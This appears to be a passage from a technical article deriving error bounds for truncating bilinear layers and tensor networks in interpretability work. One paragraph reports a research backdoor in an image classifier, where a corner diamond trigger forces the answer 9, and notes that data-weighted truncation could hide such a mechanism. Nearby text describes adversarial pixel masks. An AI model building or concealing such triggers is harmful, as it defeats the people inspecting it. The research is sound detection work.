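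In a second case, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one-layer models without biases to find the second-largest of four numbers. Accuracy passed 90% on the three input distributions that were not symmetric about zero. It stayed at about 50% or below on the six symmetric ones, because a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x.

Along an output direction u, a layer with biases computes xᵀQx + 2ℓ·x + g, where the vector ℓ and the number g collect the linear and constant terms of all units. Putting a 1 in front of the input turns this back into a pure quadratic form. With x̂ = (1, x), the output is x̂ᵀQ̂x̂, where Q̂ has g in its top left corner, ℓ along the rest of the first row and column, and Q in the remaining block. Truncating Q̂ to rank k leaves discarded eigenvalues of which the largest has size |λ̂ₖ₊₁|, and since |x̂|² = 1 + |x|²,

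|e(x)| ≤ (1 + |x|²)|λ̂ₖ₊₁|

This bound is usually not sharp, because it covers all vectors of the same length as x̂, including those whose first entry isn't 1. Suppose the truncation drops a single eigenvector with first entry p₀ and remaining entries p. The error is λ̂(p₀ + p·x)², and its maximum size over inputs of length r is |λ̂|(|p₀| + r|p|)². For r = 10, the simple bound is 101|λ̂|. The worst case is 100|λ̂| if p₀ = 0, but only |λ̂| if p = 0, because the dropped term is then constant.

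When several eigenvectors are missing, the error has the form

e(x) = γ + 2h·x + xᵀFx

where γ, h and F are the corner, border and block of the discarded part of Q̂. Finding its maximum over a ball is the trust-region problem, named after a family of optimisation methods that solve it at every step. Let f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of F, and hᵢ the component of h along the i-th eigenvector. For any number μ greater than f₁ and any x of length r,

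2h·x + xᵀFx = μr² + 2h·x − xᵀ(μI − F)x ≤ μr² + Σᵢ hᵢ²/(μ − fᵢ)

The inequality follows from completing the square, which works because μI − F has only positive eigenvalues. Every such μ gives a valid upper bound, and the best one solves

Σᵢ hᵢ²/(μ − fᵢ)² = r²

At this μ the bound is exact. *Minimizing a Quadratic over a Sphere* (Hager, 2001) gives the condition for an optimal input, which in this notation is (μI − F)x = h, where μI − F has no negative eigenvalues. The solution x has components hᵢ/(μ − fᵢ), and μ must be chosen so that x has length r. This length decreases as μ rises. When f₁ is a simple eigenvalue, Hager shows that the required μ lies between f₁ + |h₁|/r and f₁ + |h|/r, so bisection on this interval finds it.

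If h₁ = 0, the equation may have no root above f₁. Then μ = f₁, and the worst input has an extra component along the top eigenvector that brings its length to r. A layer without biases has h = 0, so it always falls under this case, and the result is again r²f₁. Covering all lengths up to r also requires μ ≥ 0. The same calculation with −F and −h gives the most negative error. After adding γ to both extremes, the larger absolute value is the worst case.

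The simple bound is the same formula with a worse choice of μ. If μ is the largest eigenvalue of the discarded part of Q̂, then γ + μr² + Σᵢ hᵢ²/(μ − fᵢ) equals (1 + r²)μ.

For example, if the error is x₁² + 1.2x₁ + 3.2x₂, then F has eigenvalues 1 and 0 and h = (0.6, 1.6). For r = 1, the equation 0.36/(μ − 1)² + 2.56/μ² = 1 has the root μ = 2. The worst input is (0.6, 0.8), with an error of 0.36 + 0.72 + 2.56 = 3.64. The largest eigenvalue of the lifted matrix is about 1.83, so the simple bound is about 3.66. The gap between this bound and the worst error grows as the inputs get longer.

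| Input length | Exact worst-case error | Simple bound | Worst case after restoring the linear term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.64 | 3.66 | 1 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 18.3 | 9 |
| 10 | 114 | 185 | 100 |

The last column assumes that the description also includes the missing linear term 1.2x₁ + 3.2x₂, which takes one more vector. Storing this vector is often a better use of space than storing another eigenvector, because a linear term 2ℓ·x by itself gives Q̂ two eigenvalues, |ℓ| and −|ℓ|, and so takes two eigenvectors to represent. If we truncate only Q instead of Q̂, and keep ℓ and g exactly, the error is again r²|λₖ₊₁|.

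For a single layer, an eigendecomposition of F followed by the search for μ is enough. For much larger problems, *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems* (Hazan and Koren, 2014) gives a faster method, a short series of eigenvalue computations whose total running time matches that of a single one up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, the algorithm returns an input whose error is within a chosen ε of the maximum, so a guarantee has to add ε to that error. The formula above doesn't need this correction, because it gives an upper bound even if the search for μ stops early.

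### An embedding before the layer

The image classifiers of Pearce and colleagues multiply the pixels by an embedding matrix A before the bilinear layer. The layer's input is then Ax, where x is the image, and the truncation error is

(Ax)ᵀE(Ax) = xᵀ(AᵀEA)x

The largest error over images of unit length is therefore the largest absolute eigenvalue of AᵀEA. This is at most σ²|λₖ₊₁| and can be much smaller, where σ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector.

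Pearce and colleagues map each eigenvector qᵢ back through the embedding weights A and display it as the pixel pattern Aᵀqᵢ. The output is the sum of λᵢ(Aᵀqᵢ·x)², so each pattern correctly shows what its term responds to. But the patterns generally have different lengths, and for an input of length 1, a term can contribute at most |λᵢ||Aᵀqᵢ|². An eigenvector with a modest eigenvalue and a long pattern may therefore matter more than one ranked above it.

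The patterns also need not be orthogonal, even though the eigenvectors are. Suppose a truncation drops two eigenvectors, both with eigenvalue 1, whose patterns are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Each term alone contributes at most 1 on a unit input. The matrix of their sum has rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36) and eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so the worst-case error is 1.8. If the second dropped eigenvector had eigenvalue −1 instead, the terms would partly cancel and the worst-case error would be 0.6. The largest discarded eigenvalue in the hidden space is 1 in both cases.

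Decomposing AᵀQA itself avoids this. Its eigenvectors are orthogonal in pixel space, and truncating its eigendecomposition gives the smallest worst-case error over images of bounded length at any given rank.

This bound still covers vectors that are not images. The worst-case input is an eigenvector, which typically has entries of both signs, while brightness can't be negative. Finding the exact worst case over images with pixels between 0 and 1 means maximising a quadratic form over a box. This is NP-hard in general, since it includes the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. (If the groups are labelled 0 and 1, the number of such links is the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links.) Maximising over the ball, which contains the box, is tractable.

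### Weighting by the data

The embedding maps the ball of images to an ellipsoid in the hidden space, and an ellipsoid can also come from data. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs on some dataset, and assume for now that their mean is zero and Σ is invertible. The set of inputs with

xᵀΣ⁻¹x ≤ ρ²

is an ellipsoid that extends further in the directions where the data vary more. Writing x = Σ^{1/2}y turns it into the ball |y| ≤ ρ and the error into yᵀ(Σ^{1/2}EΣ^{1/2})y. The worst-case error over the ellipsoid is ρ² times the largest absolute eigenvalue of Σ^{1/2}EΣ^{1/2}.

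*Solving the Trust-Region Subproblem by a Generalized Eigenvalue Problem* (Adachi, Iwata and colleagues) describes the same change of variables for a general ellipsoid, but notes that the matrix square root can take a lot of computation and be numerically unstable. Its method avoids the root by solving one eigenvalue problem of twice the size, which also handles a linear term. Without a linear term, it is enough to compute the eigenvalues of ΣE, which are the same as those of Σ^{1/2}EΣ^{1/2} and need no root. If the data have a nonzero mean, centring the ellipsoid on it adds a linear term and a constant to the error, which gives the problem already solved for biases.

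Since xᵀΣ⁻¹x averages d over the data, ρ² must be around d or larger to cover typical inputs. By Markov's inequality, ρ² = 100d covers at least 99% of inputs for any distribution. For normally distributed inputs with d = 512, ρ² = 640 covers more than 99.9%.

The best eigenvectors to keep can depend on the data's covariance Σ. Suppose Q has eigenvalue 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the output is 3x₁² + x₂², and the data has variances 0.1 and 1 along the same axes. Over unit vectors, keeping only the first eigenvector leaves an error of at most 1, while keeping only the second leaves up to 3. On the ellipsoid with ρ = 1, keeping the first still leaves an error of up to 1, from the input (0, 1), but keeping the second leaves at most 0.3. The order reverses because Σ^{1/2}QΣ^{1/2} has eigenvalues 0.3 and 1.

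In this example Σ and Q share their eigenvectors. When they don't, the best directions to keep are generally not eigenvectors of Q. Truncating Σ^{1/2}QΣ^{1/2} keeps terms of the form νᵢ(gᵢ·x)², where νᵢ is an eigenvalue of this weighted matrix and gᵢ is Σ^{-1/2} times the corresponding eigenvector. The vectors gᵢ are usually not orthogonal, but the projections gᵢ·x are uncorrelated over the data and each has variance 1. |νᵢ| therefore measures how much each term contributes on the data.

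For any input distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, the average error is exactly the trace of ΣE. The error's variance depends on more than Σ, but for normally distributed inputs it is twice the sum of the squared eigenvalues of ΣE. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a formula of this kind, with Σ equal to the identity, to compare two networks from their weights alone. They tested it against measured outputs on nine input distributions for the four-number task. The correlation exceeded 0.9 on eight of them, including one with correlated inputs, but fell to 0.61 on the ninth, where one of the four numbers was always −10. These results give some support to the normality assumption, but models with four inputs are a weak test, and the comparison was between networks, not between a layer and its truncation.

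An ellipsoid doesn't always give a smaller bound than a ball. For inputs normalised to length √d, the variances average at most 1 across directions. With ρ² = d, the ellipsoid is narrower than the ball in directions where the variance is below 1 and wider where it is above 1. The worst case over inputs that lie in both sets can therefore be smaller than the worst case over either set alone. If s, t ≥ 0 and sI + tΣ⁻¹ − E has no negative eigenvalue, then e(x) ≤ sd + tρ² for these inputs, and one can search for the s and t that minimise this bound.

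The tighter bound, however, depends on the dataset again. A direction with almost no variance in the data gets almost no weight in the truncation, even though a network can be very sensitive to it. Pearce and colleagues found that digit classifiers trained without noise had eigenvectors concentrated on a few outlying pixels. They used this pattern to build a mask confined to edge pixels that fewer than 1% of the training images use. Adding the mask to images caused more misclassifications than adding random masks did. Data-weighted truncation would probably discard those eigenvectors first.

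Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a similar weakness. They trained a classifier of house-number photographs to answer 9 whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. This worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The network's outputs on clean images were almost the same before and after the change, but their comparison of the weights showed a difference. They were testing similarity measures, not truncation, but covariances from clean images could hide such a mechanism in the same way.

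One can compute both bounds for the same truncation, whether or not a guarantee limited to an ellipsoid of data counts as global. In the two-dimensional example, keeping the second eigenvector gives bounds that differ tenfold, entirely because of inputs along the first axis, where the data have little variance.

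## Bounding several outputs of one layer at once

The bound |λₖ₊₁| covers only one output, but a digit classifier has ten and a layer inside a language model may have hundreds. Each output direction has its own interaction matrix, so a truncation that is exact for one output can have a large error for another. If a layer computes x₁² and 5x₁² + 4x₂², keeping one eigenvector per output is exact for the first but leaves an error of up to 4 in the second on unit-norm inputs.

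Eigenvectors of different outputs overlap, so an input along one output's eigenvector usually changes the other outputs too. Pearce and colleagues had this problem when they built image masks to push a classifier towards one chosen digit. They replaced each eigenvector with a row of the pseudo-inverse of a set of ten top eigenvectors. Each row has a dot product of one with the eigenvector it replaces and zero with the other nine.

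### The length of the error vector

Take m orthonormal output directions and truncate the interaction matrix of each. Write Eⱼ for the part dropped from the j-th matrix and τⱼ for the largest absolute eigenvalue of Eⱼ. The errors xᵀEⱼx are the coordinates of an error vector e(x), so on unit-norm inputs

|e(x)|² = Σⱼ (xᵀEⱼx)² ≤ Σⱼ τⱼ²

The square root of the right-hand side is the separate bound, so called because it uses each output's spectrum on its own. It also covers every unit direction u in the span of the m directions, because the error along u is u·e(x), whose magnitude is at most |e(x)|. The bound therefore still holds if a later layer reads a combination of outputs, along such a direction, that nobody has examined.

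The separate bound is sharp only if a single unit vector is the worst-case input for every output, meaning that it is an eigenvector of every Eⱼ with eigenvalue τⱼ or −τⱼ. Suppose instead that ten outputs each drop one eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01, and that these ten eigenvectors are orthogonal. The coordinates of e(x) are then 0.01(qⱼ·x)². The squares (qⱼ·x)² add up to at most one, so |e(x)| never exceeds 0.01, while the separate bound is √10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.032. Mean squared errors, however, add exactly over orthonormal outputs, whatever their eigenvectors.

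### The spectral norm of the discarded tensor

Stacking E₁, …, E_m gives a third-order tensor with m × d × d entries. Its spectral norm is the largest value of

|Σⱼ uⱼ xᵀEⱼy|

over all unit vectors u, x and y. This is the definition that Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, use. It allows x and y to differ. In the layer they are the same vector, but the extra freedom makes no difference. For a fixed u, the matrix E(u) = Σⱼ uⱼEⱼ is symmetric, so the largest value of |xᵀE(u)y| is its largest absolute eigenvalue, and setting both x and y to the matching eigenvector reaches it. With x = y, the best u points along e(x) and gives |e(x)|. The spectral norm of the discarded tensor is therefore exactly the worst-case length of the error vector.

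Hillar and Lim prove that deciding whether a tensor has a given spectral norm is NP-hard. Their proof encodes a problem about graphs (points joined by links) in matrices that are themselves symmetric, so it applies to bilinear layers as well. In a simplified version, the layer has one input per point and one output √2·xᵢxⱼ per link. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus from 1965, the largest squared length of the output over unit inputs is

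1 − 1/ω

where ω is the size of the largest group of points that all have links to each other. For a triangle, the input (1, 1, 1)/√3 gives three outputs of √2/3, whose squares add up to 2/3 = 1 − 1/3. Finding ω is a classic hard problem, and any fast method for the worst-case length would solve it. To make these matrices the discarded part of a truncation, add one more input z and a term 10z² to every output, and keep one eigenvector per output.

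Hillar and Lim rule out fast approximation only at a relative accuracy of about 1/(2N²), where N is the input size of the tensor, so a cruder estimate could still be fast to compute.

The difficulty comes from the number of outputs. In *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm*, Hu, Jiang and Li (2022) show that for a fixed number of outputs the computation takes polynomial time, though they say their exact method cannot be implemented in practice. They also give a method based on a grid of points on a sphere, which worked on simulated tensors with up to six slices, each with at least 50 rows and columns.

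The worst-case length of the error vector is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E(u) over all unit u, so one can estimate it by computing this eigenvalue for a grid of directions u and keeping the maximum. If every direction lies within an angle φ of some grid line, the true worst case is at most the grid's maximum divided by cos φ, because the worst error vector has a component of at least cos φ times its length along one of the grid lines. With two outputs, 180 directions one degree apart give φ = 0.5° and an answer within 0.004% of the true value, but with ten outputs the same φ needs more than 10¹⁹ directions.

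The length of e(x) at any single input x is a lower bound on the worst-case error. Following Hu and colleagues, one can evaluate e(x) at the top discarded eigenvector of each output and keep the greatest length. To improve this bound, one can set u to the direction of e(x), replace x with the top eigenvector of E(u), and repeat. The length never decreases, but it may settle below the true maximum, so a guarantee requires an upper bound.

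### Upper bounds from flattening

We can bound |e(x)| by flattening the tensor into a matrix with m rows and d² columns, where row j lists the entries of Eⱼ. Multiplying this matrix by the vector of all products xᵢxⱼ gives e(x). The vector of products has length |x|² = 1, so |e(x)| is at most the largest singular value of the flattened matrix, which we call the pairs bound. The square of this bound is the largest eigenvalue of the m × m matrix with entries tr(EᵢEⱼ), so computing the bound requires only that smaller matrix. For a single output, the pairs bound is the square root of the tail energy.

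The same inequality holds for every way of flattening a tensor, and *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) uses it to analyze image networks. *Operator Norm Inequalities between Tensor Unfoldings on the Partition Lattice* (Wang, Dao Duc and colleagues, 2016) proves that merging two indices raises the spectral norm by at most a factor of the square root of the smaller index's dimension. The pairs bound merges the two input indices, so it can be too large by a factor of up to √d, or about 23 for 512 inputs. The bound is too large by the full factor of √d when every Eⱼ is a multiple of the identity.

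A different flattening places E₁, …, E_m on top of each other in a matrix with md rows and d columns. Since |xᵀEⱼx| ≤ |Eⱼx| for a unit vector x,

|e(x)|² ≤ Σⱼ |Eⱼx|² ≤ largest eigenvalue of Σⱼ Eⱼ²

The stacked bound is the square root of this eigenvalue. It is exact for one output, and it never exceeds the separate bound, because the largest eigenvalue of a sum is at most the sum of the largest eigenvalues. When there are fewer outputs than inputs, a result of Wang and colleagues implies that the bound is too large by a factor of at most √m, where m is the number of outputs. For ten classes, that factor is about 3.2.

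In the table, ten outputs drop eigenvalues that all have absolute value 0.01.

| What each output drops | Exact worst case | Separate bound | Pairs bound | Stacked bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eigenvector, the same for all outputs | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| One eigenvector, orthogonal to those of the other outputs | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 50 eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, orthogonal to those of the other outputs | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
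| The product 0.02·x₁xⱼ₊₁, with x₁ common to all outputs | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

The pairs bound is loose when each output drops many eigenvalues of similar size. The stacked bound is loose when the outputs each multiply the same input by something different. Both take little compute, and the smaller of the two is also a valid bound.

### Directions that are not orthogonal

The vectors that produce a classifier's scores are rarely orthogonal in the layer's output space. If only the scores matter, one can treat the list of scores as the output, and everything above still applies. The angles between the vectors matter when bounding the error in the layer's own output vector, which other parts of the network may use differently.

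Let U be the matrix with the directions uⱼ as columns, and suppose that they span the output space. Pearce and colleagues rebuild the layer from its separate interaction matrices with the pseudo-inverse U⁺, which satisfies UU⁺ = I. In terms of outputs,

f(x) = Σⱼ (uⱼ·f(x)) uⱼ⁺

where uⱼ⁺ is the j-th row of U⁺. Truncation errors pass through the same formula, so the error in f is Σⱼ (xᵀEⱼx)uⱼ⁺. Its length is at most the length of the list of errors divided by the smallest singular value of U.

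If u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), then u₁⁺ = (1, −0.75) and u₂⁺ = (0, 1.25). If the truncated outputs are off by 0.1 and −0.1, the list of errors has length 0.14, but the error in f is (0.1, −0.2), which has length 0.22. For two unit vectors with cosine c > 0, the error in f can be at most 1/√(1 − c) times as long as the list of errors. This factor is 1.6 here, where c = 0.6, and 10 when c = 0.99.

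Directions learned from data often outnumber the output dimensions, which makes them linearly dependent. Pearce and colleagues allow for this, but they recover each interaction matrix with the identity uⱼ·uᵢ⁺ = 0 for i ≠ j, which holds only for linearly independent directions. Truncating each matrix separately can also break the linear relations between them. If u₃ = u₁ + u₂, the full matrices satisfy Q₃ = Q₁ + Q₂, but the truncated ones generally don't. The pseudo-inverse then gives a least-squares fit to the truncated outputs, and the dot product of that fit with u₃ may not equal the truncated output for u₃.

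### The difference of two outputs

A classifier's decision depends on differences between scores. After truncating classes a and b separately, the error in their difference is

xᵀ(E_a − E_b)x

so the worst case over unit inputs is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E_a − E_b. By the triangle inequality this is at most τ_a + τ_b. The sum is exact when one vector is a top eigenvector of both tails with opposite signs. If each class drops 0.01(q·x)² with the same q, the error in the difference is zero, although the sum of the separate bounds is 0.02. If the two classes drop orthogonal eigenvectors, it is 0.01.

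This lets us certify individual predictions. The lead of output a over output b in the full layer equals its lead in the truncated layer plus xᵀ(E_a − E_b)x. If the truncated lead on a unit input exceeds the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue of E_a − E_b, then a also leads b in the full layer. With ten classes, certifying the top class takes nine such comparisons.

When only one difference between outputs matters, truncating Q_a − Q_b directly is better. Truncating Q_a and Q_b separately to rank k gives a difference of rank at most 2k, and no matrix of that rank approximates Q_a − Q_b better than its own truncation to rank 2k. Pearce and colleagues decomposed this difference for the classifier that compares images with a target digit and has two outputs, True and False. They consistently found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest close to zero.

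Ten classes give 45 pairwise differences between outputs, and subtracting the same matrix from all ten interaction matrices changes none of them. Subtracting their average before truncating can reduce the number of eigenvectors needed. For example, if every class's output contains the term −3(p·x)², truncating each matrix separately may use ten eigenvectors to represent p, although that term never affects a prediction.

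### A hundred eigenvectors or a few shared outputs

In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that ten eigenvectors for each of the ten classes were enough to keep a handwritten-digit model within 1% of its full accuracy. The model had 300 inputs and 300 hidden units, so W and V contain 180,000 numbers. The hundred eigenvectors contain 30,000, which is still a lot to read.

The alternative is to look for output directions that several classes share. One flattens the full tensor (not just its discarded part) to outputs × input pairs and takes the singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix. This gives orthonormal output directions a₁, a₂, … and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. Each aᵢ has an ordinary interaction matrix Sᵢ, whose squared entries add up to σᵢ², and one can split Sᵢ into eigenvectors as before. The method amounts to rotating the outputs so that the first few directions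 hold as much of the tensor's energy as possible. If one keeps s directions and truncates their matrices, then on unit inputs

|e(x)|² ≤ τ₁² + … + τₛ² + σₛ₊₁²

where τᵢ is now the largest discarded eigenvalue of Sᵢ. The last term is the pairs bound for the directions dropped entirely, and it can be loose for the same reason as before.

Ten outputs have at most ten shared directions, so keeping all of them with ten eigenvectors each again gives a hundred vectors. Any saving has to come from dropping directions or from faster eigenvalue decay within each matrix. The saving can be large. For example, let output j be cos θⱼ·(x₁² − x₂²) + sin θⱼ·2x₁x₂, with ten angles θⱼ spaced 18° apart. Every output has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and its eigenvectors lie at the angles θⱼ/2 and θⱼ/2 + 90°, so the ten outputs have twenty different eigenvectors. The flattened matrix has only two nonzero singular values,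 and the two matching interaction matrices have four eigenvectors in total.

Sharing can also increase the number of eigenvectors needed. The outputs x₁² and x₂² need one eigenvector each. Their singular values are equal, so the decomposition isn't unique, and an algorithm may return (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and (x₁² − x₂²)/√2, which need two each. The singular value decomposition minimises the energy left over after keeping s output directions, without accounting for how many eigenvectors the resulting matrices need.

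Pearce and colleagues tried the shared version on a handwritten-digit model. The most important direction separated digits built around an upright stroke (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal stroke, chiefly 5. The next direction split digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Some directions mostly reflected a single digit, such as 5 or 6, and the less important ones were harder to describe. The researchers judged the results "not particularly more interpretable" than decomposing digit by digit. They judged this by eye and did not report accuracy or error after truncation, so their results don't show which method makes better use of a fixed number of vectors.

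They expect the shared version to become more useful, and more expensive, as the number of classes grows. The expense may be smaller than the flattened matrix suggests. The output directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix with entries tr(QᵢQⱼ), and the weights give that matrix directly as

½P[(WWᵀ) ⊙ (VVᵀ) + (WVᵀ) ⊙ (VWᵀ)]Pᵀ

For the layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, the largest matrix in this formula has about 4 million entries, while the full tensor has 134 million.

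## Truncating multi-layer tensor networks

When one bilinear layer feeds another, the second layer multiplies pairs of the first layer's outputs. The result is a polynomial of degree four in the input, and it depends quadratically on any truncation error in the first layer. With L layers the degree can reach 2^L.

### Eigenvectors of eigenvectors

In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues extended the eigendecomposition to several layers in the most direct way. They start at the last layer, with the interaction matrix for an output direction such as the score for the digit 3. Each eigenvector of that matrix is a direction in the previous layer's output space, so it has its own interaction matrix in that layer, which can be decomposed in turn. Repeating this down to the first layer gives a tree that reproduces the output exactly if one keeps every branch.

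The tree of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. A network of width 300 has 300 eigenvectors per digit in the last layer, 90,000 in the layer below and 27 million in the one below that. Pearce and colleagues expect the method to help with small networks made only of MLPs, but not with large models unless someone improves it.

Pearce and colleagues tried the method on a two-layer classifier of handwritten digits. For each digit, the second layer typically had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one. For the digit 6, the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue responded to sharp lines specific to a 6, and vague shapes of other digits counted against it. The eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue responded to sharp lines that don't belong to a 6, and vague 6-like shapes counted against it. They suggest that this helps the network reject digits that merely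 resemble a 6.

Pruning the tree causes errors that multiply. Suppose a second-layer eigenvector has eigenvalue λ, and a is the exact value of the first layer's output along it. Truncating the first layer replaces a with ã, where |a − ã| ≤ τ on unit inputs. The output then changes by

λ(a² − ã²) = λ(a − ã)(a + ã)

which is at most 2|λ|μτ in size, where μ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the first-layer matrix for that eigenvector. With λ = 4 and μ = 3, a first-layer error of 0.1 can become an output error of 2.4. Second-layer eigenvectors that one drops entirely add an error of up to |λₖ₊₁||h|², where h is the first layer's output vector. Its maximum length is the spectral norm of the first layer's tensor, so the pairs and stacked bounds apply to it.

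### One tensor for the whole network

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exponential growth by using one set of directions for each layer, shared by all branches. Its architecture, called a χ-net, consists of a linear embedding, L bilinear layers and a linear unembedding that produces the class scores. The input starts with a constant 1, so the polynomial can contain terms of every degree up to 2^L.

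In a network of L bilinear layers, the last layer takes two copies of the previous layer's output, each computed from two copies of the output before it, and so on. Writing out all the copies gives a tree with 2^L copies of the embedding at the bottom and the unembedding at the top. This tree is a tensor network, a large tensor written as smaller tensors joined along shared indices, called bonds. The large tensor has one output index and 2^L input indices, and feeding the same input vector into every input index gives the network's output. All copies of a layer have the same weights, so there are only L different bilinear layers to store.

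In a three-layer network, bond 1 is the bond above the embedding, and bonds 2, 3 and 4 are the bonds above the three bilinear layers, in order. Bond 1 appears eight times in the tree, bond 2 four times, bond 3 twice and bond 4 once, so there are 15 bonds to truncate. A network with L layers has 2^(L+1) − 1.

### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

The algorithm of Dooms and colleagues, ODT, is named after its three steps. It first symmetrises each bilinear layer in its two inputs.

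1. Orthogonalisation works from the embedding upwards. It flattens each layer's tensor to a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, and factors this matrix as RQ, where the rows of Q are orthonormal. Q replaces the layer, and the next layer absorbs R on both of its inputs. At the end every layer except the unembedding has orthonormal rows, and the network computes the same function as before.

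2. Diagonalisation works from the unembedding downwards. For each bond it computes a Gram matrix G, which measures how much each direction in that bond contributes to the whole tensor. At the top bond, G = UᵀU, where U is the unembedding. Further down, let g₁, g₂, … be the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix one bond higher, and let S₁, S₂, … be the layer's interaction matrices for the matching eigenvectors. Then

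G = Σⱼ gⱼSⱼ²

3. Truncation keeps the r eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues at each bond, and multiplies them into the layers on either side. All copies of a bond get the same eigenvectors. The smaller network is again a χ-net.

For one layer and one output direction, G = Q², where Q is the interaction matrix. G therefore has the eigenvectors of Q and eigenvalues λᵢ², so ODT gives the ordinary truncated eigendecomposition. With several outputs, ODT finds one set of input directions for all of them, whereas the decomposition described earlier finds a separate set for each output.

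The time grows as L·h⁴ for L layers of width h, so it increases only linearly with depth. Dooms and colleagues say that memory, which grows as h³, is the main obstacle for wide models.

### Squared errors add over the bonds

*Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors* (Grasedyck, 2009) introduced the method that ODT adapts. Cutting one bond splits the tree in two and flattens the large tensor into a matrix, whose singular values determine how many dimensions the bond needs. If only that bond is truncated, the squared Frobenius norm of the error (the sum of its squared entries) equals the tail energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values dropped. But truncating every bond at once could in principle cause a larger error than the separate errors would lead one to expect.

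Barthel (2025), in *Tree tensor network states represent low-energy states faithfully*, gives a short proof that the squared errors at worst add. Let T be the full tensor, and number the bonds from the inputs towards the output. Truncating bond b is a projection P_b, and truncating all n bonds gives T′ = P₁P₂…PₙT. Then

T − T′ = (T − P₁T) + P₁(T − P₂…PₙT)

The first part is orthogonal to everything that P₁ keeps and the second part lies inside it, so their squared norms add. A projection can't lengthen anything, so one can leave out the P₁ in front of the second part and get an upper bound. Repeating the argument for P₂, P₃ and so on gives

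‖T − T′‖² ≤ Σ_b ‖T − P_bT‖²

The right-hand side is the sum of the tail energies at all the bonds, calculated from the original tensor. For a three-layer χ-net it equals 8t₁ + 4t₂ + 2t₃ + t₄, where tᵢ is the tail energy at bond i. Dropping a dimension just above the embedding therefore adds eight times as much to this bound as dropping one with the same singular value just below the unembedding.

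The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem implies that every network with the same bond dimensions has a squared error of at least the largest single tail energy, as Barthel also notes. Since the sum of the 15 tail energies is at most 15 times the largest, the truncated three-layer network is at most √15 ≈ 3.9 times as far from the original as the best such network. *An Efficient Randomized Hierarchical Tucker Decomposition* (2026) takes a similar approach for a faster algorithm whose individual truncations are only nearly optimal, but it bounds the total error with the triangle inequality, which adds the errors instead of their squares.

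After truncation, one can compute ‖T − T′‖ directly, without the bound. Its square is ‖T‖² + ‖T′‖² − 2⟨T, T′⟩, and because the copies of each layer are identical, one can compute each term layer by layer. The bound is still useful for choosing the bond dimensions before truncating.

### Trace or Frobenius norm

Suppose the aim is a relative error of at most ε, so that ‖T − T′‖ ≤ ε‖T‖. Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil (2018), in *Learning with tree-based tensor formats*, split the allowance equally. With n bonds, the tail energy at each one may be at most ε²/n times the sum of all the squared singular values there. Dooms and colleagues cite this proof, but their condition is

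‖G‖² − ‖G′‖² ≤ (ε²/n)‖G‖²

where G′ is the truncated Gram matrix and ‖·‖ is again the Frobenius norm. The eigenvalues of a Gram matrix are already squared singular values, as Grelier and colleagues and *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (2017) both state. Its squared Frobenius norm is therefore a sum of fourth powers. The correct condition uses the trace:

tr(G) − tr(G′) ≤ (ε²/n)·tr(G)

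The difference can be large. Suppose one layer with a single output has an interaction matrix with one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, and we keep only the first. The fourth powers of the eigenvalues sum to 1.01, and the discarded ones contribute 0.01, or about 1%. With three bonds, the printed condition is met at ε = 0.18. But the squares sum to 2 and the discarded ones contribute half of that, so the actual relative error is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The trace condition is not met for any ε below 1.22.

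Using fourth powers always underestimates the tail's share, because it gives the large singular values even more weight. The error is probably one of notation, since Dooms and colleagues call the eigenvalues of G "singular values", and the printed condition would be right if they were. The error doesn't affect their accuracy measurements, which come from running the truncated network on test images.

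### From the whole tensor to the outputs

A small ‖T − T′‖ limits the error on every input, but less tightly than one might hope. The output is the inner product of T with the list of all products of 2^L entries of x̂ = (1, x), and the length of that list is |x̂| raised to the power 2^L. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the output error is at most

(1 + |x|²)^(2^(L−1)) · ‖T − T′‖

| Layers | Degree | Bonds truncated | Factor for inputs of length 1 | Factor for inputs of length 9 |
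|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 82 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6,724 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 16 | 45 million |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 256 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

A three-layer network with one input x can reach the factor of 16. Suppose it computes

a((1 − x)/√2)⁸ + c((1 + x)/√2)⁸

with a > c > 0, and the truncation keeps one dimension per bond. This drops the second term, whose tensor has norm c. At x = 1 the dropped term equals 16c, while at x = 0 it is only c/16.

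In the same example, the single output needs only one dimension at the top bond, and each of the other 14 bonds drops a singular value of c. The same dropped term appears 14 times in the bound on ‖T − T′‖, so the bound is √14·c ≈ 3.7c, although the true value is c.

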